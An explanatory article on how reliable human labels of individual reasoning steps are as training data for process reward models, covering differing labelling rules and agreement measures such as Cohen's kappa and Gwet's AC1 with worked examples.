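# How reliable are human labels of individual reasoning steps as training signals?

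## Step labels, process reward models and reliability

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually in mathematics, for correctness. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of several solutions written by a language model, and to reward that model during further training. A PRM learns from step labels, which judge each step as correct, incorrect or, in some schemes, neutral. People wrote the first large collections of step labels by hand. Software now produces many of the labels, but developers still tend to check that software against human judgement, so human judgements of individual steps affect many PRMs, directly or indirectly.

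Two people may label the same line of algebra differently. A training set usually contains one label per step, with no record of how confident the annotators were.

### How a label becomes a score

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling screen with a school algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator; the task is to find the numerator, which is 14. The first five steps below paraphrase a model-written solution from that screen. The sixth step, which contains an error, and the scores in the last column are invented.

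| Step | Label | Training target *y* | PRM score *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x. | correct | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2. The denominator is then 3x − 7. | correct | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3. Therefore x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | correct | 1 | 0.97 |
| 4. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7). | correct | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5. Expanding, 5x = 6x − 14. | correct | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6. So x = 7. | incorrect | 0 | 0.05 |

After each step *t* the PRM outputs a probability $q_t$ that the step is correct. Training adjusts the model to make the cross-entropy loss small:

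$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t) \,\right]$$

If step 6 is labelled 0, a score of 0.05 gives a loss of only about 0.05 (−ln 0.95). If the labeller had accepted the step, the same score would give a loss of about 3.0 (−ln 0.05), and training would push the score up. The formula doesn't account for uncertainty about the label, so labelling errors can change what the model learns.

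Strictly, most of these labels describe the solution up to and including a step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked labellers to mark only the first major mistake, then labelled every earlier step correct and everything from the mistake onwards incorrect. Lightman and colleagues did not train on any steps after the first incorrect one. The usual reason, which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeat in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, is that later steps inherit the error, so their own correctness is ill-defined. However, first-error labelling cannot record a recovery, and Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, argue that current reasoning models can go back and repair a mistake, making the solution sound again.

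To compare whole solutions, developers need a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives 0.046 for the solution above. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, use the lowest step score, 0.05. Multiplication slightly penalises longer solutions (six steps at 0.98 give 0.89, twelve give 0.78), though in Lightman and colleagues' tests the choice of method changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

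One use of a PRM's solution scores is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one with the highest score. A wrong solution can win if the PRM overrates its faulty step, and a larger N creates more chances for that mistake. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* with a large mathematics PRM applied to data-analysis tasks. Accuracy fell from 31.3% to 29.1% when N rose from 8 to 16.

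The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates solutions and learns to favour those that receive higher rewards. Wang and colleagues gave a reward after every step. Qiu and colleagues averaged the step scores and weighted that average equally with the final result. A mistaken label can affect more here than in best-of-N, because it can change what the language model writes as well as which finished solution is chosen.

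### Outcome reward models and the two founding studies

An outcome reward model (ORM) does the same jobs but is trained only on whether the final answer is right. A program can check this against an answer key, so no human labeller is needed.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of what this misses. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly works out 6 masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day" and doubles the 6 to get the right answer, 12. An ORM is trained on this solution as a correct one, although a labeller who reads the steps can reject the second step. When a solution is wrong, the ORM's label doesn't show where the error is. For the algebra above, it gets a single "incorrect" for all six lines, with nothing to identify line 6.

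The same DeepMind team ran the first thorough comparison of feedback on final answers and feedback on reasoning steps, using grade-school word problems. Without reward models, training on final answers alone and training on human-written solutions gave similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. To make faulty reasoning rare among correct answers, however, the team needed either step-level feedback or a reward model that had learned to imitate it.

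Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected PRM800K, about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. When their large process reward model (PRM) chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of a 500-problem subset, clearly more than either an outcome reward model (ORM) or a majority vote over final answers. Because the two reward models had different training sets, the team repeated the comparison at small scale, using the large PRM instead of humans to label the solutions, and step-level feedback again gave better results.

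The 78.2% figure dates from the GPT-4 era and is of historical interest, but researchers were still training on PRM800K in the autumn of 2026.

### Where human labels enter in 2026

Human labelling is slow. Participants in the pilot for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models in logic and science, took about ten minutes per entry and earned 2 US dollars for each. Monte Carlo labels are a common substitute, and Wang and colleagues used them to replace human labellers entirely. A model continues the solution several times from the step being labelled. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Other teams have a stronger language model judge each step, or use a proof checker.

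Some researchers still train PRMs on human labels. Gan and colleagues combine a random 20% of PRM800K with a larger supply of final-answer labels. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares PRM800K with step labels for proofs made using Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics mechanically. They trained the same small model once on each dataset. The Lean-trained model scored higher on four of five benchmarks, while the PRM800K-trained model scored higher on the fifth, ProcessBench, by 83.0 to 74.9. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labelling, because the Lean data consist of proofs and PRM800K consists of problems with short answers.

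Other projects start with human labels and then produce more automatically. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade whole proofs, rather than individual steps, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to reproduce the grades. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, but the verifier that produced them had still learned from the mathematicians' grades, including any grading habits they shared. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes human-labelled steps being used in the same way, as seed data for larger, automatically built datasets.

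Researchers also use human judgement to tune and check automatic labellers. Qiu and colleagues had experts vet the explanations of typical errors used in the labelling prompt, then compared the labeller's output with human judgement in 100 spot checks and found 86% agreement. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a project on question answering with document search, the research team labelled 50 solution paths by hand and agreed with the automatic labeller on 84% of steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses human labels as the ground truth and reports that Monte Carlo labels deviate from them.

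People also supply the answer keys for benchmarks such as ProcessBench. The PRM in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which rates steps in writing software tests, reached 77.1% accuracy against a human-verified key. That figure reflects both the model's mistakes and any mistakes in the key. A wrong label in an answer key, or in the few examples that guide an automatic labeller, affects every use of them, whereas a wrong label in PRM800K is only one of 800,000.

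### Reliability and validity

Step labels are reliable to the extent that the same step gets the same label again, and valid to the extent that the label matches whether the step is sound. Measurements can be reliable without being valid. If several people measure a shelf with a tape that is missing its first centimetre, their readings will differ by only a millimetre or two, but all will be about a centimetre too long. Averaging many readings reduces the random error (the scatter) but not the shared bias (the extra centimetre).

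A majority vote can correct labellers' independent errors but not errors they all share, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate. If three labellers each mislabel 10% of steps independently, in a scheme with only two labels, any two of them agree on 82% of steps and the majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If all three instead mislabel the same 10% because they share a misconception, they agree on every step, but the majority vote is wrong on 10%.

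It is easy to find steps that could mislead several labellers in the same way. In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags' contents then match. A model-written solution makes a plausible error by counting five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour. If Bob receives a blue ball, for example, he has two and may return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the probability is 1/3, not 1/6. The PRM passed the step, and hurried labellers could well pass it unanimously. The labellers for PRM800K saw many persuasive errors because the team deliberately sent them wrong solutions that its current PRM rated highly. They did have the correct final answers, which helps in a case like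 this one. Labellers would also agree perfectly if they passed every step without reading it.

The gap between reliability and validity is clearer with Lean, which returns the same verdict on the same formal proof every time but can reject a step because of how it was coded, even when the mathematics is sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had an AI model review 30 rejected steps in each of six error categories. In the four categories that concerned coding, the model judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, and the team dropped those categories. In each of the two largest categories of supposed mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 sound. The AI reviewer can also be wrong, and agreement among several models would not prove it right. Four commercial models all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs in the team's benchmark, which could mean that the models make the same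 mistakes or that some of the 26 labels are wrong.

Disagreement between labellers is also hard to interpret. Carelessness causes some of it, but two careful people can differ because one demands more justification or because the rules leave the case open. For example, the Lean procedure can label a true but poorly argued step incorrect, whereas the ProcessBench rules accept a gap in the argument unless it undermines the solution. Two labellers who each followed one of these conventions could disagree without either making a mistake. The face-mask solution leaves similar room for disagreement on a smaller scale, because "2 days in a day" is nonsense but the multiplication beside it is the one the problem needs. In data analysis, a program may guess a column name, get an error message and try again. Qiu and colleagues gave such steps a separate score of 0.5 after finding that existing PRMs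 often treated them as fatal errors.

To clean their data, Uesato and colleagues discarded the work of labellers who agreed too little with the others, and Lightman and colleagues removed labellers who did too poorly on test questions that the researchers had marked themselves. Both practices remove careless labellers, but they can also remove someone who is consistently stricter than the rest, or who is right where the rest are wrong. The remaining labels will show higher agreement in either case.

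## What labellers are told to count as a correct step

Labelling rules differ from project to project, so a step that counts as correct in one dataset can be incorrect in another.

Four projects gave labellers different instructions. Uesato and colleagues asked them to find the first "major mistake", meaning a step that expresses incorrect information, or one after which the solver cannot reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to rate each step positive, neutral or negative, up to and including the first negative one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked only for the position of the earliest error and listed four kinds: wrong mathematics, invalid logic, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues,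 2025) collected a label for every step of olympiad solutions written by leading models of 2025, and told annotators to document any error "no matter how minor".

The studies also gave labellers different material. Uesato and colleagues supplied a reference solution. Pandit and colleagues supplied the official solution and reminded labellers that other approaches could be valid. Zheng and colleagues provided reference solutions because their annotators, who had doctoral-level training, hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Lightman and colleagues showed only the final answer, since a full solution might bias labellers towards one approach. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked people to rewrite mistaken steps, as some rewrites stayed too close to the reference solution even though the earlier steps followed a different, valid approach.

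### One solution, four sets of labels

In this invented problem, a farmer buys 52 metres of fence at £4 a metre and uses all of it for a rectangular pen. Grass seed costs £3 per square metre. What is the total cost of the fence and seed for the largest possible pen? The answer is £715, but the solution below reaches £685.

| Step | Uesato and colleagues | PRM800K | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
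| 1. Two neighbouring sides add up to 26 m. | correct | positive | correct | correct |
| 2. A 6 m by 20 m pen, for example, would cover 120 m². | correct | neutral | correct | correct |
| 3. The largest pen is a square, 13 m by 13 m. | correct | positive | correct | incorrect |
| 4. Its area is 13 × 13 = 159 m². | incorrect | negative | first error | incorrect |
| 5. The fence costs 52 × £4 = £208. | incorrect | no label | no label | correct |
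| 6. The seed costs 159 × £3 = £477, so the total is £685. | incorrect | no label | no label | incorrect |

Step 2 is unnecessary but harmless. Step 3 is true, but the solver doesn't prove it. Step 4 contains an arithmetic error (13 × 13 is 169), which carries over into step 6. Only steps 1 and 4 get equivalent labels in every column. The first and last columns both contain three correct and three incorrect labels but disagree on steps 3 and 5, so comparing totals would miss the difference.

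These labels follow a fairly literal reading of each set of rules, and step 3 is the most debatable. Hard2Verify annotators reject an "unfounded logical leap" but accept a known theorem if its conditions hold. Many people know that a square has the largest area for a given perimeter. A PRM800K labeller who couldn't check the claim quickly would mark it negative and stop there, so step 4 would have no label.

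### Whether a step has to make progress

PRM800K is the only one of the four with a separate label for steps that are right but unhelpful. Lightman and colleagues describe this label, neutral, in two ways. In the main text, they use it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or one that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. In their appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, a positive step also moves the solution forward, and any other step is negative.

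The two descriptions lead to different labels for ordinary steps. A restatement of the problem is positive under the main text's description because it is correct and reasonable, but neutral under the appendix's because it makes no progress. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the main text's description and probably negative under the appendix's, because few labellers would call it appropriate.

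The labels in a sample that OpenAI released with the dataset follow the appendix. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solution first restates the goal, then proposes factoring both numbers into primes, and the labeller marked both steps neutral. The restatement is clearly neutral, but the proposal is open to dispute. The reference solution also uses prime factorisation, so another labeller could reasonably count choosing a good method as progress.

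In the first phase of the project, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several candidate steps at a time. The solution then continued from a positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often contained long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. For the second phase, the team generated whole solutions in advance, so a neutral label no longer affected which step came next. Anyone who trains on PRM800K still has to decide how to treat neutral labels. Zheng and colleagues counted them as correct.

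Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, used the same three labels for numerical reasoning questions. They also defined a neutral step as correct but unhelpful in reaching the answer, but they labelled irrelevant steps negative, along with errors. A labeller could therefore mark the detour in step 2 as neutral for being unhelpful or negative for being irrelevant. Only about a tenth of their human labels were neutral, but the team copied the rarer labels to balance the training set, which raised the neutral share to a quarter and gave more weight to any inconsistency between neutral and negative labels.

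Uesato and colleagues had no label for progress, but their definition of a major mistake includes steps that the solver has to reverse to reach the right answer. "Let us leave out the cost of the fence" states nothing false, but it is a major mistake because the solver can't reach £715 without undoing it. Step 2 doesn't need to be undone, so it still counts as correct.

### How much justification a step needs

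Whether a labeller should accept a true claim without a proof depends on the researchers' instructions. Uesato and colleagues left justification out of their definition of a correct step, so a labeller would normally accept such a claim. But their definition sets no minimum size for incorrect information, so even a tiny error can make a step incorrect. In one solution about buying cookies, a labeller rejected a step that correctly gives the cost as $6, probably because a calculator note beside it multiplies 60 by 0.1000000000000002.

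Zheng and colleagues told annotators to reject a missing justification only if it affected the solution's validity. This rule is easy to apply to the pen problem, because the claim about squares is true and doesn't make the answer wrong. It is much harder to apply to a proof, where the problem asks for the argument itself and an annotator could say that every gap affects its validity. Pandit and colleagues count about 10% of ProcessBench as open-ended in this way, compared with 78.5% of their own benchmark. Zheng and colleagues also encouraged annotators to go beyond the listed error types and use their own expertise, which leaves room for personal standards.

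The released instructions for PRM800K told labellers to judge a step by whether they could check it easily. The limit was about 30 seconds for a step in the top category, "Great". Labellers could use a calculator for simple sums, but were to mark the step as bad if they felt they needed pencil and paper. Those rusty in an area such as trigonometry could take longer. A true step can therefore be labelled negative because it is slow to check, and how slow it is depends partly on the labeller.

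The Hard2Verify rules are stricter and more detailed. Pandit and colleagues modelled them on competition marking, where a solution must be entirely correct to earn full marks. If a solver writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator must check whether the earlier argument applies to it. If it does, the step is correct, even though the solver skipped the details. When a solver uses a theorem, the annotator checks that its conditions hold and that the solver applies it properly.

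The line between an acceptable omission and a leap is still unclear. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread out. Annotators rejected the step because it ignored one case, and added that the solver should have specified the estimate and the choice of *n*. An experienced mathematician might have filled in those last two details as readily as the details of a "similar argument".

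The step labels that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues produced with Lean can be stricter still. One of their problems concerns 1,985 numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. There are nine such primes, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 of the solution claims that any *n* such numbers contain at least (*n* − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The solver sets aside one matching pair at a time until 512 numbers or fewer remain. The count is correct because this removes at least *n* − 512 numbers, two per pair.

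The step is still labelled "incorrect". The team classes it as an unjustified assumption because the written argument does not support the count. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole solution, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6. Human labellers could easily disagree in the same way.

Missing material is also hard to label because there is no line to mark. If a proof as a whole omits a case, Pandit and colleagues have annotators mark the last step incorrect. If an intermediate result omits a case, annotators mark the step that states the result and any later steps that depend on it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues similarly mark the last step of a proof that stops too soon. In one 19-step proof, the last step only introduces the letter *S* for a sum. The sentence is correct, and all four commercial models accepted it, but it is labelled incorrect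 because the proof ends there. Zheng and colleagues describe no rule for such cases, so one annotator might mark the conclusion and another the point where the missing case belonged.

### How to treat the steps after an error

Pandit and colleagues explicitly told annotators to mark a step incorrect if it relies on an earlier error, even if the step is otherwise right. School examiners, by contrast, often give credit for such work. In the paper's toy example, a solver writes that 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 and gets 8. Annotators mark the second sum incorrect because it uses the wrong 3. The rule doesn't apply to later steps that don't depend on an error, so the fence cost in step 5 of the pen solution is still marked correct.

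Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked only the first major mistake, but the researchers then labelled every later step incorrect too, whether or not it depended on the mistake. This can produce odd labels. In one of their examples, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, a total of 65, so he is 55 short. The model's solution wrongly adds the sales to 55, subtracts this from 120 to get 65, and treats 65 as the number sold. Its last step, that Sam needed 120 crates, sold 65 and was off by 55, is entirely true but is labelled incorrect because of the earlier mistake.

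Such a label makes sense as a judgement of the solution so far, but it is misleading if read as a judgement of the last step alone.

PRM800K and ProcessBench don't label the steps that follow the first error, so they avoid having to decide whether those steps are correct. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solver who finds *x* = 2 when the value should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong number. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had more practical reasons. Stopping at the first error kept the labelling work close to that of judging a whole solution, and it made the comparison between step labels and final-answer labels fairer.

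PRMBench uses the opposite convention and counts only the erroneous steps themselves as incorrect. Researchers created this benchmark by having a language model insert errors into correct solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had instructed their models to reject every step after the first error. PRMBench's standard score would have penalised the models for this, so the team scored only the position of the first error.

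Software can make one of these conventions the default. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a documentation page for the annotation tool Potato, describes a default mode in which the labeller clicks the first incorrect step and the program marks every earlier step correct. The labels are the same whether the labeller checked those earlier steps closely or skimmed them.

### Where one step ends

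Most projects take step boundaries from the layout of the solution. Uesato and colleagues treated each new line as a step, and Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. For Hard2Verify, the models marked the start and end of each step, and the researchers discarded solutions with only a few long, dense steps.

Trivial details of layout can affect labels. In Uesato and colleagues' study, one labeller rejected a solution to a problem about counting fish because it had a blank step before the final answer. The researchers say they would have accepted the solution.

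More often, step boundaries determine how many judgements a solution receives and what each one covers. If steps 3 and 4 of the pen solution were a single step ("The largest pen is a 13 m by 13 m square, with an area of 159 m²"), labellers would mark the first error in the same place under all four sets of rules. The data would no longer show the disagreement about the unproved claim, although the labellers would still disagree about it. If step 6 were split into the seed cost and the total, two steps would be labelled incorrect because of one slip under both Uesato and colleagues' rules and the Hard2Verify rules.

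Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve models, some of which broke their work into many short fragments while others wrote long paragraphs with several ideas in each. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide the text again into logically complete steps. In one example, the model combined the equation of an ellipse and the explanation of its symbols, which had been on separate lines, into one step. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers removed those whose final answers had changed.

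Re-segmentation makes the steps within ProcessBench more alike, but it also makes them a different unit from the lines in PRM800K. A PRM trained on single lines has to judge longer passages in ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had to choose step boundaries, for a benchmark of olympiad proofs that had none. They split the proofs at paragraph breaks and merged the pieces evenly whenever there were more than thirty.

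### A possible mismatch between training and testing

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported an unexpected result in October 2026. Their Lean-trained model was ahead on the other benchmarks but lost to the PRM800K-trained one on ProcessBench, where training had barely raised its score, from 74.3 to 74.9. The team suspects that labelling conventions account for most of the gap. A step needs more justification to count as correct under Lean-based labels than under ProcessBench's, so a model trained on Lean-based labels should flag some errors too early by ProcessBench standards.

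The researchers counted these early flags, meaning those placed before the ProcessBench reference step, at three points in a separate, longer training run. They found 158 after 532 updates, 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. ProcessBench has 2,221 solutions with a marked error, so if the counts refer to those solutions, the share with an early flag rose from about 7% to 17%.

The increase fits the team's explanation but is weak evidence for it. The training data changed during the run, and only the last two measurements come from models that share training data. The sharpest rise came in just 50 updates, immediately after the team switched to its final, filtered dataset. A model that had become too prone to rejecting sound steps would also produce more early flags. The researchers also mention another possible reason for the gap in scores, which is that ProcessBench's short solutions resemble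 those in PRM800K, giving a model trained on PRM800K an advantage whatever the labelling rules.

The team has not tested its explanation and suggests an audit of the early flags. Reviewers would need to read each flagged step and decide what, if anything, was wrong with it. Steps that are true but poorly justified would support the idea that the conventions differ. If the steps were sound and well argued, the model would have been wrong to flag them, and if they were false, the ProcessBench annotators would have missed an error.

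## How often labellers of mathematical solutions agree

Labellers who follow the same rules still disagree, and how often depends on what they have to decide. Uesato and colleagues found that two labellers usually picked the same first wrong step in solutions to grade-school problems that their model tended to get wrong. Labellers had much more trouble agreeing on whether a solution contained a mistake when its final answer was right, and human labels are most useful for such solutions.

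Teams that built larger or harder datasets have published less about how often their labellers agree. Some describe how they screened their labellers but give no agreement rate. The figures for ProcessBench cover only solutions on which three labellers eventually agreed.

### One disagreement, four figures

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same ten-step solution. Ana puts the first error at step 4 and Ben puts it at step 6. Their measured agreement can range from 0% to 100%, depending on what a researcher compares.

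| What the researcher compares | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the solution contains an error | 1 of 1 |
| Every step, counting all steps after the first error as incorrect (Uesato and colleagues' training labels) | 8 of 10 |
| Only the steps that both people labelled, if each stops at the first error (PRM800K) | 3 of 4 |
| The position of the first error (ProcessBench) | 0 of 1 |

High agreement on whole solutions can hide a lot of disagreement about steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six annotators label the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Counting a difference of one step as agreement raised the 43% to 64%.

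### Kappa, weighted kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the share of cases in which two labellers gave the same label. Two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time, and they would agree very often if both used one label for nearly everything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, and rescales the result so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

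$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of cases to which the first and second labellers gave label *c*. If both call half the steps incorrect, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.8. A negative kappa means the labellers agreed less often than expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong.

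Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. That is awkward for the three labels in PRM800K, because calling a step neutral instead of positive matters less than calling it negative. Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels *i* and *j* a penalty $w_{ij}$, then compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{1i}\,p_{2j}}$$

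The term $o_{ij}$ is the share of steps that the first labeller marked *i* and the second marked *j*. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses weighted kappa for grades of 0, 0.5 and 1, so that a disagreement between 0 and 0.5 counts as smaller than one between 0 and 1. Its annotators graded five questions twice. They gave the same grade both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69, so some of the disagreement between people may come from each person's own inconsistency.

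Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way but allows any number of labellers, and they need not all label every step:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between labels that people gave to the same step. $D_e$ is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For unordered labels, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For ordered labels, researchers often square the distance between them, as in *MedTutor* (2026), where two radiologists rated AI-written teaching material.

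The choice of coefficient can affect measured agreement as much as the labels do. In this invented example, Ana and Ben label 100 steps using three possible labels.

| | Ben: positive | Ben: neutral | Ben: negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: positive** | 50 | 9 | 1 |
| **Ana: neutral** | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| **Ana: negative** | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The labellers agree on 78 steps, and ordinary kappa is 0.61. Weighted kappa is 0.70 if confusing positive with negative counts twice as much as confusing neighbouring labels, and 0.78 if it counts four times as much. Alpha with squared differences is also 0.78. Merging neutral with positive, as ProcessBench did when training on PRM800K, raises raw agreement to 96% and kappa to 0.88. Most of the disagreements in this example are about whether a correct step makes progress, and merging the labels removes them.

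### Why kappa can be near zero when raw agreement is high

Kappa can also change a lot when errors become rarer, even if labellers agree just as often. In each of the next three invented examples, two labellers judge the same 100 solutions as correct or incorrect and agree on 90 of them.

| | Errors common | Errors rare | Ben passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say incorrect | 45 | 1 | 0 |
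| Only Ana says incorrect | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only Ben says incorrect | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both say correct | 45 | 89 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on errors | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0 |

When errors are rare, Ana and Ben each reject six of 100 solutions. They would then agree on 88.7% of them by chance (0.94² + 0.06²), so their 90% agreement is barely better than chance. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect.

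In real data, kappa is regularly low despite high raw agreement when one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to a yes-or-no question about completeness only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, although the published figures imply raw agreement of about 88%. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.70 for two people who labelled reasoning errors in logic puzzles, but the values for individual error types ranged from no agreement to perfect agreement. The paper attributes this range to many of those errors being very rare.

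Graded scores have the same problem when they cluster. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.043 for one rating, slightly worse than chance, even though 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale. Nearly all the scores were so close together that two drawn at random would also have been close.

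### Objections to kappa, and what to use instead

The prevalence effect makes it hard to compare kappas between studies. Two equally careful teams can get very different values because one labelled a larger share of faulty solutions than the other. In mathematics, that share varies widely. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those in the hardest olympiad-level subset.

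Critics also question how kappa defines chance agreement. It is calculated as if labellers assigned labels at random in fixed proportions, but someone who checks that 13 × 13 is 169 isn't guessing. Oddly, kappa can also rise when one labeller is stricter than the other. If all ten disagreements in the rare-error example came from Ana rejecting solutions that Ben accepted, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would rise from 0.11 to 0.15.

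A popular alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed. It keeps the form of kappa but uses another estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, with $\pi$ as the average share of cases that the labellers call incorrect, the estimate is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Gwet based the AC1 statistic on the assumption that people guess only on hard cases, and that few cases are hard when nearly all the labels are the same. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is therefore low when errors are rare, whereas kappa's is high. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, AC1 was 0.846 and kappa was 0.411 for the same answers.

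However, AC1 has a serious weakness as a measure of agreement on step labels. It is 0.89 in the last column of the table above, even though Ben may not have read a single solution. A developer who relied on AC1 could not tell Ben apart from a labeller who sometimes finds the same errors as Ana.

Agreement on errors is more informative here. If both people reject *a* solutions, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them rejects, it equals

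$$\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

Agreement on rejected solutions is the chance that a solution rejected by one labeller, picked at random from both labellers' rejections, was also rejected by the other. It isn't corrected for chance and doesn't cover solutions judged correct, which need a separate figure. But a PRM has to learn what errors look like, and this measure shows directly whether labellers can find the same ones. Publishing all four counts would be better still, because readers could then calculate any of these measures.

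### Grade-school problems: 0.915 and 0.34

Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates before hiring labellers. The test used model-generated solutions in which three of the researchers agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to label at least three out of four correctly, and 21 passed. With so few questions, someone who was right half the time would have a 31% chance of passing.

The team then had two people label each solution for a fifth of the training problems. They removed four of the 21 labellers for agreeing with their partners less than 75% of the time, which also removed 21% of the training labels. The researchers reviewed the disputed cases and found that these four had typically made mistakes. This suggests that their low agreement came from carelessness or lack of skill rather than unusually strict standards.

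The remaining labellers agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. In a separate evaluation of only solutions with correct final answers, the team had two people judge each solution. The two agreed on whether the whole solution was correct 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34.

The researchers attribute the difference to how obvious the mistakes are. A solution with a wrong answer often contains one fairly obvious error, while in a solution with a right answer it can be harder to say whether a step is wrong, as in the "2 days in a day" solution.

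This is a plausible reason for the drop in raw agreement from 92% to 87%, but most of the drop in kappa comes from a rise in chance agreement. The published figures imply that chance agreement was at most about 12% on the location of the first error, because labellers had many steps to choose from, and about 80% on whether a solution with the right answer was sound, because labellers accepted most of these solutions. Even if raw agreement had stayed at 92%, kappa would have fallen to about 0.6.

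The low kappa still points to a real problem. If both labellers rejected solutions equally often, 87% agreement and a kappa of 0.34 mean that each rejected about 11% of them. When one rejected a solution, the other also rejected it only about 41% of the time. The same labels would have an AC1 of 0.84, which would give a developer little reason to worry.

### How rarely two labellers rejected the same solution

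For each of ten systems, Uesato and colleagues had two labellers judge 200 solutions with correct final answers. The reported error rate was the share of solutions a labeller rejected, averaged over the two labellers. They also gave a range for each system, from the share that both labellers rejected to the share that at least one rejected.

For one system, the average was 3.5% and the range was 0.5% to 6.5%. Of 200 solutions, then, about 13 had at least one rejection, and both labellers rejected only one. They agreed on the other 187 and on that one, which makes raw agreement 94%. If each rejected seven solutions, kappa is

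$$\kappa = \frac{0.940 - (0.965^2 + 0.035^2)}{1 - (0.965^2 + 0.035^2)} \approx 0.11$$

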